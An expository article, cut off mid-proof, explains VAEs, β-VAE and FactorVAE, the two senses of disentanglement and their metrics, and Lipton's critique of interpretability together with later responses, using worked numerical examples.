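# Decomposition and disentanglement in latent representations, and Lipton's critique of interpretability

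## What is a latent representation, and when is it called disentangled?

A latent representation is the short list of numbers, or code, into which a machine-learning model compresses an input such as an image. The space of all possible codes is the model's latent space, which usually has between a few and a few hundred dimensions. Individual dimensions seldom have an obvious meaning. In *Hierarchical Disentangled Representations*, Esmaeili, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2018) say this is why researchers seek disentangled representations, in which a change to one number corresponds to one interpretable change in the input.

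In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) proposed a broader aim called decomposition, in which the designer chooses a structure for the latent space, such as clusters or sparsity. Independence between dimensions is one option, but it may be the wrong one for complicated data. Part of their motivation was interpretability, for which they cited a 2016 paper by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton. Their proposal concerns variational autoencoders, a particular kind of model, and the term "disentanglement", which researchers had used in two different senses.

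### The variational autoencoder

*dSprites*, a standard set of test images, helps illustrate the parts of such a model. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) built the set in *β-VAE*, and Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released it under that name. Later papers often call it 2D Shapes. Each black-and-white image has 64 × 64 pixels and shows one square, ellipse or heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Shape, scale, orientation and the two positions are the factors of variation, meaning the properties that differ between data points. The five factors are therefore exactly independent, so knowing a shape's size, for example, gives no information about its position.

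Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which joins two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a probability distribution over codes z, written q(z|x). Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, gave their 2D Shapes models ten code dimensions, so their encoder outputs ten means and ten standard deviations for each image, which define one Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve per dimension. To sample a code, the program multiplies random noise by the standard deviations and adds the means. The decoder turns the sampled code back into an image by giving each of the 4,096 pixels a probability of being white, which defines a distribution over images, p(x|z). The designer also fixes a distribution over codes in advance, called the prior, p(z). It is usually a standard normal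 distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in every dimension.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over all images:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). This reconstruction term is high when the decoder, given a sampled code, assigns high probability to the original image. It favours narrow, well-separated encodings, because each sampled code then clearly corresponds to one image. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. It pulls the encoding of every image towards the prior. Kingma and Welling derived the whole expression as a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data, so maximising it also tends to make the model better at generating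 images.

For a Gaussian encoding with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a standard normal prior, the divergence in each dimension is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If one dimension of an image's encoding has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, its divergence is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The shift in the mean contributes 0.50 nats and the smaller standard deviation contributes 0.32. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image has zero divergence, but its values are noise and carry no information about the image. Researchers call such a dimension collapsed to the prior.

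The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues differs from this model by one number, a weight β on the divergence:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The β-VAE with β = 1 is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues proposed values above 1, which they expected to encourage disentangled codes. Mathieu and colleagues later re-examined that expectation.

Both objectives work on the encodings of single images, whereas most definitions of structure in a latent space concern all the encodings together. The aggregate encoding, q(z), is the average of q(z|x) over the whole dataset. Sampling from it takes two steps: pick an image at random, then draw a code from that image's encoding. For 2D Shapes it is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians. If one dimension tracks horizontal position, each image contributes a narrow bump at the place that corresponds to its position, and the bumps add up to a broad distribution.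 The aggregate can therefore lie close to the prior while every individual encoding lies far from it. Kim and Mnih give the exact relation, following earlier work:

average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between images and codes, which measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The VAE therefore penalizes both this information and any mismatch between the aggregate encoding and the prior.

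### Independent dimensions and single factors

In one sense, a representation is disentangled when the dimensions of the aggregate encoding are statistically independent. Knowing the value of one dimension then gives no information about the others, and q(z) equals the product q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … of the distributions of the separate dimensions. The usual measure of dependence is the total correlation, the KL divergence between q(z) and that product, which is zero exactly when the dimensions are independent. This definition doesn't require any dimension to correspond to size, position or any other property of the images.

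*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) defines disentanglement in another sense, as the degree to which each dimension of a representation captures at most one true factor. To measure it, Eastwood and Williams train a separate regression model to predict each factor from the representation and record how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. A dimension's score ranges from 0, if it contributes equally to predicting every factor, to 1, if it contributes to predicting only one. They distinguish disentanglement from completeness, the degree to which a single dimension captures each factor, and from informativeness, the accuracy of the predictions.

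Independence does not imply alignment with the factors. Take two factors, a horizontal position f₁ and a vertical position f₂, and suppose that they are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Let the code be

z₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and z₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2.

This code measures position along the two diagonals instead of the horizontal and vertical axes. It loses no information, and z₁ and z₂ are again independent standard normal variables. But each depends equally on both factors, so both score 0 on Eastwood and Williams' scale. Eastwood and Williams note that when the data depend on a linear mixture of factors with a spherically symmetric distribution, no method can recover the factors except up to a rotation.

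The diagonal code's independence depends on the Gaussian assumption. In the actual 2D Shapes images, the positions form a square grid, so a shape far out along one diagonal must lie near the middle of the other. The diagonal code is therefore uncorrelated but not independent. There is still an exact counterexample. With columns and rows numbered from 0 to 31, z₁ is the column plus the row, minus 32 if the sum exceeds 31, and z₂ is the row. All 1,024 pairs of values occur equally often, so the dimensions are exactly independent, even though z₁ changes with both positions. A neural network would be unlikely to learn this code.

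Alignment does not imply independence either. Eastwood and Williams note that a single dimension with an ordinary prior cannot accurately represent a circular factor such as orientation. In a trained β-VAE, Higgins and colleagues found two dimensions that seemed to hold the cosine and sine of the orientation. Each dimension captures only one factor, as Eastwood and Williams require, so the code is aligned, though it is incomplete because it uses two dimensions for one factor. The two dimensions are dependent because the squares of an angle's cosine and sine always sum to 1.

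### How Kim and Mnih score a model

Mathieu and colleagues judged their models on 2D Shapes with a metric from Kim and Mnih, which tests for alignment with the factors. It requires images whose true factors are known. The procedure starts by discarding every dimension that has collapsed to the prior, and then runs as follows:

1. Choose one factor, for example scale.
2. Generate 100 images that share one value of that factor while the others vary at random.
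3. Encode the images, and divide each code dimension by its standard deviation over the full dataset, so that dimensions with a large range do not distort the comparison.
4. Find the dimension whose values vary least across the 100 images. Its index, paired with the chosen factor, makes one vote.
5. Repeat until there are 800 votes, and count how often each dimension won for each factor.
6. Assign to each dimension the factor for which it won most often. The score is the share of votes that this rule classifies correctly.

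If a dimension tracks only scale, its variance drops to almost zero whenever scale is fixed, so it gets every vote for scale. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among the five factors gives 0.2. Kim and Mnih call the metric an error rate, but they report accuracies, so higher is better.

In the diagonal code, fixing either horizontal or vertical position reduces the variance of both dimensions by the same amount. The selected dimension therefore doesn't indicate which factor was fixed, so the code scores 0.5, the chance level for two factors, even though its dimensions are independent.

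However, the test is coarser than Eastwood and Williams' definition. If one dimension mostly follows horizontal position but also slightly follows scale, and another follows scale alone, the first still varies least when horizontal position is fixed, and the second when scale is fixed. Every vote is therefore correct, even though the first dimension captures two factors. Kim and Mnih themselves note that the metric also needs a way to generate images with one factor held constant, and that it does not suit data whose factors depend on one another.

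Kim and Mnih designed their metric to replace an earlier one by Higgins and colleagues, which takes pairs of images that share one factor, averages the absolute differences between their codes, and trains a linear classifier to predict the shared factor. That classifier can reach 100% when the code has separated all factors but one, because the missing factor can be identified by elimination. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that doesn't encode orientation but still gets a perfect score when shape is left out of the test. Under their metric, a model that encodes four of the five factors in a dimension each and doesn't encode the fifth would score about 0.8.

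How disentangled a model appears depends considerably on the metric. Higgins and colleagues reported 99.2% on 2D Shapes for a β-VAE with β = 4, against 61.6% for an ordinary VAE. Kim and Mnih used their own metric and a different network, and found a mean score of about 0.73 over ten training runs with the same β. These models struggled to separate orientation from shape. Across their models, the rank correlation between the two metrics was only 0.44. Agreement between metrics also depends on the data. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) reports that a large comparison found that five of six metrics correlated on dSprites, but only mildly on more realistic images.

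Settings also differ between papers that use the Kim and Mnih metric. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200 images and 800 new votes for the final score, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses batches of 64, with 10,000 votes for training and 5,000 for evaluation. Kim and Mnih found their metric much less sensitive to such settings than the earlier metric, so these differences probably matter less than the choice of metric.

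### From factorial codes to the β-VAE

The idea of disentanglement is older than the VAE. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber trained autoencoders with a penalty on any code dimension that the others could predict, aiming for a factorial code, one whose dimensions are independent. Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method that matured in the same decade, treats signals as linear mixtures of independent sources and searches for a matrix that unmixes them. If at most one source is Gaussian, independent outputs recover the sources up to their order and scale. Under those assumptions the two senses of disentanglement very nearly coincide, which may be why later writers switched so easily from one to the other.

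The two senses differ for images of objects, which are not linear mixtures of their factors. Higgins and colleagues warned that independent dimensions need not be disentangled in their sense, and gave ICA as an example. ICA's components scored 42% on their metric for 2D Shapes, slightly below the 46% for raw pixels.

The β-VAE paper took its definition of disentanglement from a 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, in which a single dimension should respond to changes in a single factor and stay relatively unaffected by changes in the others. The training method came from *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), the forerunner of the β-VAE, where a VAE was trained under pressure towards redundancy reduction and statistical independence, two ideas from neuroscience. The β-VAE was therefore trained towards independence, although its definition of disentanglement was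 in terms of factors.

Kim and Mnih made the same combination explicit in FactorVAE, which adds a penalty on total correlation to the VAE objective, and they scored the model by its alignment with the factors. Its best mean score on 2D Shapes was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the β-VAE, at a similar reconstruction error. They called low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. An encoder that ignores its input and returns the prior for every image has a total correlation of zero, but its code carries no information about the image. Low total correlation is necessary when the factors are independent and each occupies its own dimension, but not when a factor is spread over two dimensions, such as an orientation encoded as its cosine and sine.

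Mathieu and colleagues describe independence as the typical meaning of disentanglement in the literature, citing Bengio and colleagues and Eastwood and Williams, among others. They treat the recovery of true factors as a more ambitious definition that much earlier work had assumed. But Higgins and colleagues and Kim and Mnih took the factor-based definition from the same review by Bengio and colleagues, so the literature was less settled on independence than Mathieu and colleagues suggest.

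## What did Lipton argue about interpretability?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that machine-learning researchers often call their models interpretable without saying what the word means or what purpose it serves. He considered that researchers might share a definition that nobody has written down, or might have no clear definition, in which case their claims have a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature pointed to the second explanation, because papers gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability and applied the term to models with quite different properties.

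Lipton first made the case in a 2015 KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. He presented the paper at a workshop in 2016 and revised it in 2017, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) republished it in 2018. The paper is mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict a known label, such as a diagnosis, from an input. Lipton chose this scope to examine the common claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He does not discuss VAEs or disentanglement, so the paper is only indirectly relevant to latent spaces, the subject for which Mathieu and colleagues cited it.

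### Why people ask for interpretations

Lipton takes the demand for interpretability as a sign that people have goals that the usual measures of a supervised model leave out. Those measures, such as accuracy, require only the model's predictions and the correct labels. If they captured everything that mattered, nobody would need an interpretation as well. For example, an employer may want a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but can't write a function that measures ethics to include in the training objective.

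The inference has exceptions. Lipton notes that some people may feel more at ease with a model they understand. But Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, reached a similar diagnosis. They trace the need for interpretability to incomplete formalisation of a problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify their uncertainty about a missile's location, but they can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where a problem is well studied, as in aircraft collision avoidance, or where errors matter little.

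Lipton found five goals, or desiderata, in the literature. One is trust, which has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, then testing its accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It can also mean confidence that the model will serve the real goal once it is in use. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data. Willingness to hand over control also depends on which cases a model gets wrong. Handing over control is not expected to make results worse if the model fails only where people also fail, but human supervision may remain worthwhile if it fails on cases that people find easy.

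Another goal is causality. Researchers hope a model will reveal causes, but supervised learning finds associations, and an unobserved factor may cause both of the associated variables. An interpretation can suggest a hypothesis to test experimentally but can't confirm it.

Lipton uses a model of pneumonia patients to illustrate the goal of transferability, the ability to work in conditions unlike those of the training data. The model predicted each patient's probability of death and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Kim and Doshi-Velez's 2017 tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, traces this rule to models that Cooper and colleagues built in 1997 for a project on cost-effective health care. Patients with asthma did die less often, which Lipton attributes to doctors considering them high-risk and treating them more aggressively.

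Some invented figures show why an accuracy test would miss the problem. Suppose that 8% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 12% would die under ordinary care, but only 5% die because they receive intensive care. A model that predicts death rates of 5% with asthma and 8% without would match the hospital's records. It would also be accurate on further patients from the same hospital, since those with asthma received intensive care too. But if the hospital used the predictions to decide who needs intensive care, patients with asthma would lose it, their death rate would rise to 12%, and the model's prediction of 5% would no longer be accurate.

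A readable rule helps here because a doctor can see that it is implausible. But someone needs medical knowledge or further data to find out that treatment accounts for the pattern, and in the ACM version, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton says only that the lower risk is "presumably" due to treatment. The error can also occur without a neural network. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, points out that linear models also fail to distinguish essential correlations from spurious ones, and that people often blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares.

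A readable model can be easier to manipulate. The credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a type of linear model. Borrowers can improve their FICO scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which lowers their debt ratio without making them better able to repay.

The remaining goals are informativeness and fair decisions. Lipton compares an uninformative model to an adviser who, when a student asks where to submit a paper, just names one conference. The answer may be right, but the student can't combine it with what they already know. A model that predicts reoffending accurately may still discriminate by race. Lipton argues that for people to contest automated decisions, an explanation must contain claims that they can show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision when they do. He found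 little in the interpretability literature that addressed this.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides the proposed ways to make models interpretable into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, size can mean the size of the whole tree or the number of steps in one prediction. A full tree with 20 levels has 2²⁰, or about a million, endpoints, but each prediction needs only 20 answers. A person could follow one prediction but couldn't take in the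 whole tree. Lipton concludes that being a linear model, rule list or decision tree doesn't by itself make a model interpretable, since a very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep learning. A user can have this kind of transparency without understanding the resulting model, because nobody may be able to interpret a million weights even when training provably finds the best ones.

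Lipton's decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. In a decomposable decision tree, a node might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, each weight might represent the strength of association between one feature and the label. Decomposability doesn't depend on whether a model is easy to simulate. A linear model with a million clearly named features could be decomposable but far too large to simulate, while a model with three anonymous inputs could be easy to simulate but not decomposable, because nobody could say what the inputs are. Mathieu and colleagues use "decomposition" for a different idea, which concerns the distribution of codes in a latent space.

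The requirement for intelligible inputs can rule out even linear models. Designers often improve a linear model by combining or transforming its features, and a weight on a transformed feature is only as easy to understand as the transformation. In his blog post, Lipton asks whether people must choose between simple models with uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models with simple features.

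Even when every input is clear, Lipton warns against accepting decomposability blindly. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk, he notes, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. He gives no figures, but an invented population of 2,000 people shows how the sign can change:

| Group | Flu among vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
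|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both older and younger people. But older people are more prone to flu and also more likely to get vaccinated, so flu is more common among vaccinated people overall. A linear regression on vaccination alone gives vaccination a weight of +1.2 percentage points. Adding an indicator of old age changes that weight to −6 points.

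Both weights are calculated correctly. Each measures the association between vaccination and flu with the model's other features held fixed, and the two models have different features. A reader therefore can't interpret a weight without knowing what else the model includes, which makes it harder to understand a model one part at a time. Each weight has an exact statistical meaning, but it doesn't support the intuitive reading that a positive weight means vaccination raises the risk of flu.

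The blog post has a similar example, in which a model predicts diabetes. If the data include both sugar intake and blood glucose, a much better predictor, the model will shift weight to blood glucose, so sugar intake may not get the large positive weight one might expect. Among thousands of correlated features, some that seem obviously harmful may even get negative weights. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, raise a broader objection to this divide-and-conquer strategy. They argue that explaining the parts of a trained system doesn't show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge its safety.

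### Explanations after the fact

Post-hoc explanations can be useful even if they don't reveal how a model works. Lipton thinks people are interpretable only through such explanations, since they may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. Designers can also add post-hoc explanations to an existing model without reducing its accuracy.

Some explanations take the form of text. Krening and colleagues used one model to choose actions in a game and trained another to describe its strategy by reproducing explanations that human players had given. The second model's output could therefore sound plausible without being true of the first. Other explanations are visual. Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images to excite particular units in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared, probably because the training set contained many animals. Other researchers plot a network's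 internal representations in two dimensions so that similar inputs appear close together.

Local explanations describe a model's behaviour around a single input. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed slightly. Lipton warns that moving one pixel may produce a very different map. Explanation by example shows the user the cases closest to the new one in the model's internal representation, much as doctors refer to case studies.

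In the ACM version, Lipton added a criticism of how researchers judge these methods. He writes that discussions of text and visual explanations focus on their form and appeal, but that nobody has a rigorous standard for whether an explanation is correct. Some researchers just ask people which explanation they prefer.

Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead. Designers who optimise explanations to satisfy users may produce plausible falsehoods, intentionally or not. He compares this to university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities such as leadership and originality when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination.

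Lipton applies the same distinctions to linear models. He argues that they are more algorithmically transparent than deep networks, but lose simulatability when they have too many features and decomposability when they use heavily engineered ones. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs are meaningful, and their internal representations are well suited to visualisation and comparison. In earlier work on clinical records, Lipton and colleagues found that linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only with hand-engineered features. He therefore asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to define the term, then show that the model meets the definition or, for a post-hoc method, that the explanation achieves a stated objective.

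Lipton also cautions against giving up accuracy for transparency without good reason. A transparent model might win doctors' trust in the short term, but a more accurate one might do more for patients' health.

### Tests, simpler models and other replies

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They do not specify what counts as understandable, and they admit that explanation is hard to define formally. Their main contribution is a way to test claims of interpretability. In the most demanding tests, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Less demanding tests give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. The least demanding tests involve no people and rely on a proxy such as a model's sparsity.

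They consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. The disentanglement scores of Eastwood and Williams and of Kim and Mnih are such proxies when used as evidence of interpretability. Such tests meet Lipton's demand for a stated objective, but they don't show which objective matters.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition, because what makes a model interpretable varies between fields. But she denies that high-stakes decisions require a choice between accuracy and transparency. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, is equally accurate. In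 a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or criminal record. Lipton's doubts about linear models mostly concern data that need heavy feature engineering, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rudin thinks designers can also build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

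Rudin goes further than Lipton in rejecting post-hoc explanations. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation may also predict the same outcomes as the model but from different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, but features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. Her argument works against explanations meant to reproduce a model's reasoning, but it is weaker against more modest uses, such as suggesting a hypothesis to test in a laboratory.

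Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) criticize both the inherently interpretable and post-hoc approaches in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. Models that designers describe as inherently interpretable often have only one interpretable component. Attention weights, for example, show how much a network draws on each of its intermediate representations, but earlier layers may already have mixed information from several words, so the weights may not show which words mattered. Post-hoc methods meant to identify important inputs often disagree with one another. Madsen and colleagues see the central problem as faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model does.

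Some philosophers doubt that interpretability is worth defining. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and should pursue those ends directly. This extends Lipton's diagnosis. If a demand for interpretation signals a missing objective, people may be able to meet that objective without an interpretation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept that other solutions exist but see no reason to abandon the concept. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, object that researchers usually have no explanation to start from and are trying to understand the model itself. They also reply to Krishnan that interpretability may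 be useful for many purposes at once, as money is. Their reply seems right for the asthma rule, since nobody had thought to test for that error in advance, but it is less persuasive where people already know what they want to measure, such as a difference in error rates between two groups.

### Is the term better defined now?

There is still no agreed definition of interpretability, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes. The survey uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. But researchers have proposed much more exact definitions than those Lipton criticised.

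Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a particular user if two routes always lead to the same answer. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer. This definition is close to Lipton's simulatability, but the user only has to reach the model's result, not follow its steps. It also makes interpretability a matter of degree, since the routes may agree for some inputs and not for others. Checking every input is impossible in practice, because even an image of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose checking a smaller set of concepts that retains the information relevant to the task. The translation must also preserve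 the meaning of those concepts, because otherwise one could make any model pass by translating every answer into the same word.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later theory from an overlapping group, responds to Lipton directly. It sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model must use concepts as the user does, base its predictions only on those concepts, and combine them in ways the user can follow. Barbiero and colleagues say that the last condition captures both simulatability and decomposability, and claim that any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design.

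Their experiments only partly support that claim. They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that predicted the next word from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of an ordinary model. Adding a component that could use other information closed most of the gap. With that component switched off, the best combined model performed about the same as the concepts-only model. The design keeps an interpretable model intact inside a more accurate one, but the extra accuracy comes from the part that the concepts don't explain.

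The same theory makes Lipton's warning about text explanations measurable. Barbiero and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5 to write out its reasoning along with its answers, and measured how much the answers depended on the information in that reasoning. The scores were consistently above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (no dependence), so the reasoning, though plausible, was largely separate from what determined the answers.

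Recent definitions of interpretability differ. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also considers whether researchers can query a model, inspect its code, read how its developers trained it and train it again. A company could therefore make a model more interpretable by publishing its code, which would make no difference under Barbiero and colleagues' conditions. Lipton's advice to define interpretability before making claims about it is still necessary, even though there are now better definitions to choose from.

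Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, instead propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, and comparing its methods with ordinary alternatives. If researchers use a model's internal features to make it refuse harmful requests, for instance, they should check whether a well-written prompt works better. At a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. The computer scientist David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work need not lead to action immediately, but they want the field to track which findings do.

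## Why might independent dimensions be the wrong goal?

Researchers often pursue independent code dimensions, hoping that each will match a property people recognise. This works only if the properties are independent in the data, and Mathieu and colleagues argue that in complicated data they often are not. The slides for their 2019 talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) give the example of faces, where gender, beards and make-up are correlated. Sometimes one property rules out another. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) used samples from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which moustaches and goatees appeared only on men.

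Mathieu and colleagues also object that real data have too many factors for each to have its own dimension. Eastwood and Williams' definition, in which each dimension captures at most one factor, implicitly assumes at least as many dimensions as factors. A model of real data usually has far fewer, because it compresses a complex process into a short code. The true factors may not even be well defined. A smile could count as one factor or as separate movements of the mouth, cheeks and eyes. Even if the true factors are well defined, a finite dataset may not contain enough information to recover them.

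Having many factors and no definite list of them is mainly a problem for matching dimensions to factors one to one. A ten-dimensional code can't give each of a thousand factors its own dimension, but its ten dimensions could still be independent. Correlation between factors is a more direct problem for independence, because it can prevent the dimensions from both being independent and matching the factors.

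This conflict doesn't show up in dSprites and the other popular benchmarks because their factors are independent. A method that seeks independence can therefore succeed on them without being tested on correlated factors.

### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, illustrate correlated factors with photographs of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. Suppose that a dataset has 100 such photographs:

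| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45 | 5 |
| Camel | 5 | 45 |

Animal and background have a correlation of 0.8, but all four combinations occur. The obvious code has one number for the animal and another for the background. Its total correlation, the measure of dependence that FactorVAE penalizes, is 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.37 nats.

Another code keeps the number for the animal but replaces the number for the background with one for whether the background is typical of that animal. The background is typical for 90% of the cows and 90% of the camels, so the two numbers are independent and the total correlation is zero. The code loses no information, because the animal and whether its background is typical together determine the background. But replacing a cow with a camel in the same field changes both numbers, so a person would find this code harder to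 read than the one with separate numbers for animal and background, even though a penalty on dependence favours it.

An independent prior has a similar effect. If a model uses the obvious code but draws the animal and the background independently, 25% of its images will show cows on sand, compared with 5% of the data. With the other code, it can draw both numbers independently and still reproduce the data exactly.

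*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that the true factors are correlated, that the model's prior is fixed and independent, and that a smooth, invertible function can turn the distribution of the factors into the prior. Under these assumptions, a model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled, meaning that its dimensions mix the true factors. Training a VAE to fit such data may therefore work against disentanglement.

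### Training on correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues tested this with 4,260 models, of which 2,880 learned without any supervision. They sampled training images from standard synthetic datasets so that two factors tended to rise together. A parameter σ set how far the images could stray from this pattern, so a smaller σ meant a stronger correlation. For each setting they trained six kinds of VAE, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE, with six regularization strengths and five random seeds each.

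They then scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the learned code, with higher scores for more entangled pairs. They correlated object size with viewing angle in Shapes3D, a set of images of simple three-dimensional objects, and orientation with horizontal position in dSprites.

| Correlation in training | Shapes3D: correlated pair | Shapes3D: median of other pairs | dSprites: correlated pair | dSprites: median of other pairs |
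|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The effect was large in Shapes3D but much smaller in dSprites. It was also small in MPI3D, a set of robot arm images, where the strongest correlation gave 0.20 for the correlated pair and 0.16 for the others. In the Shapes3D models with strong correlations, one dimension typically followed the line along which size and angle increased together, and another followed departures from that line. Disentanglement metrics that cover all the factors at once did not reveal the problem.

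The models could generalize even though their representations were entangled. One model that Träuble and colleagues examined closely could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had almost no chance of appearing in its training data, and its codes for those combinations extended the existing pattern. It had learned a good deal about both factors without giving each its own dimension.

Whether a code should preserve a correlation depends on its purpose. People's height and foot length are strongly correlated, and a single "size" dimension may be enough to generate realistic examples. But such a code may work poorly for a population of a different age or sex, and it does not let a user change one measurement while holding the other fixed. It can also cause unfairness if one of the factors is a protected attribute, such as sex. In the experiments, a measure of unfairness between the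 correlated factors rose as the correlation grew stronger.

### Independent codes that mix the factors

Even when the true factors are independent, finding independent dimensions does not guarantee finding those factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for any two or more independent continuous factors. Their proof constructs another set of variables with exactly the same joint distribution, in which every variable depends on every factor:

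1. Replace each factor with its percentile rank, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate or reflect the resulting vector so that each new coordinate depends on all the old ones. Independent standard normal variables remain independent and standard normal after this step.
4. Reverse the conversions in steps 2 and 1, which restores the factors' original distributions.

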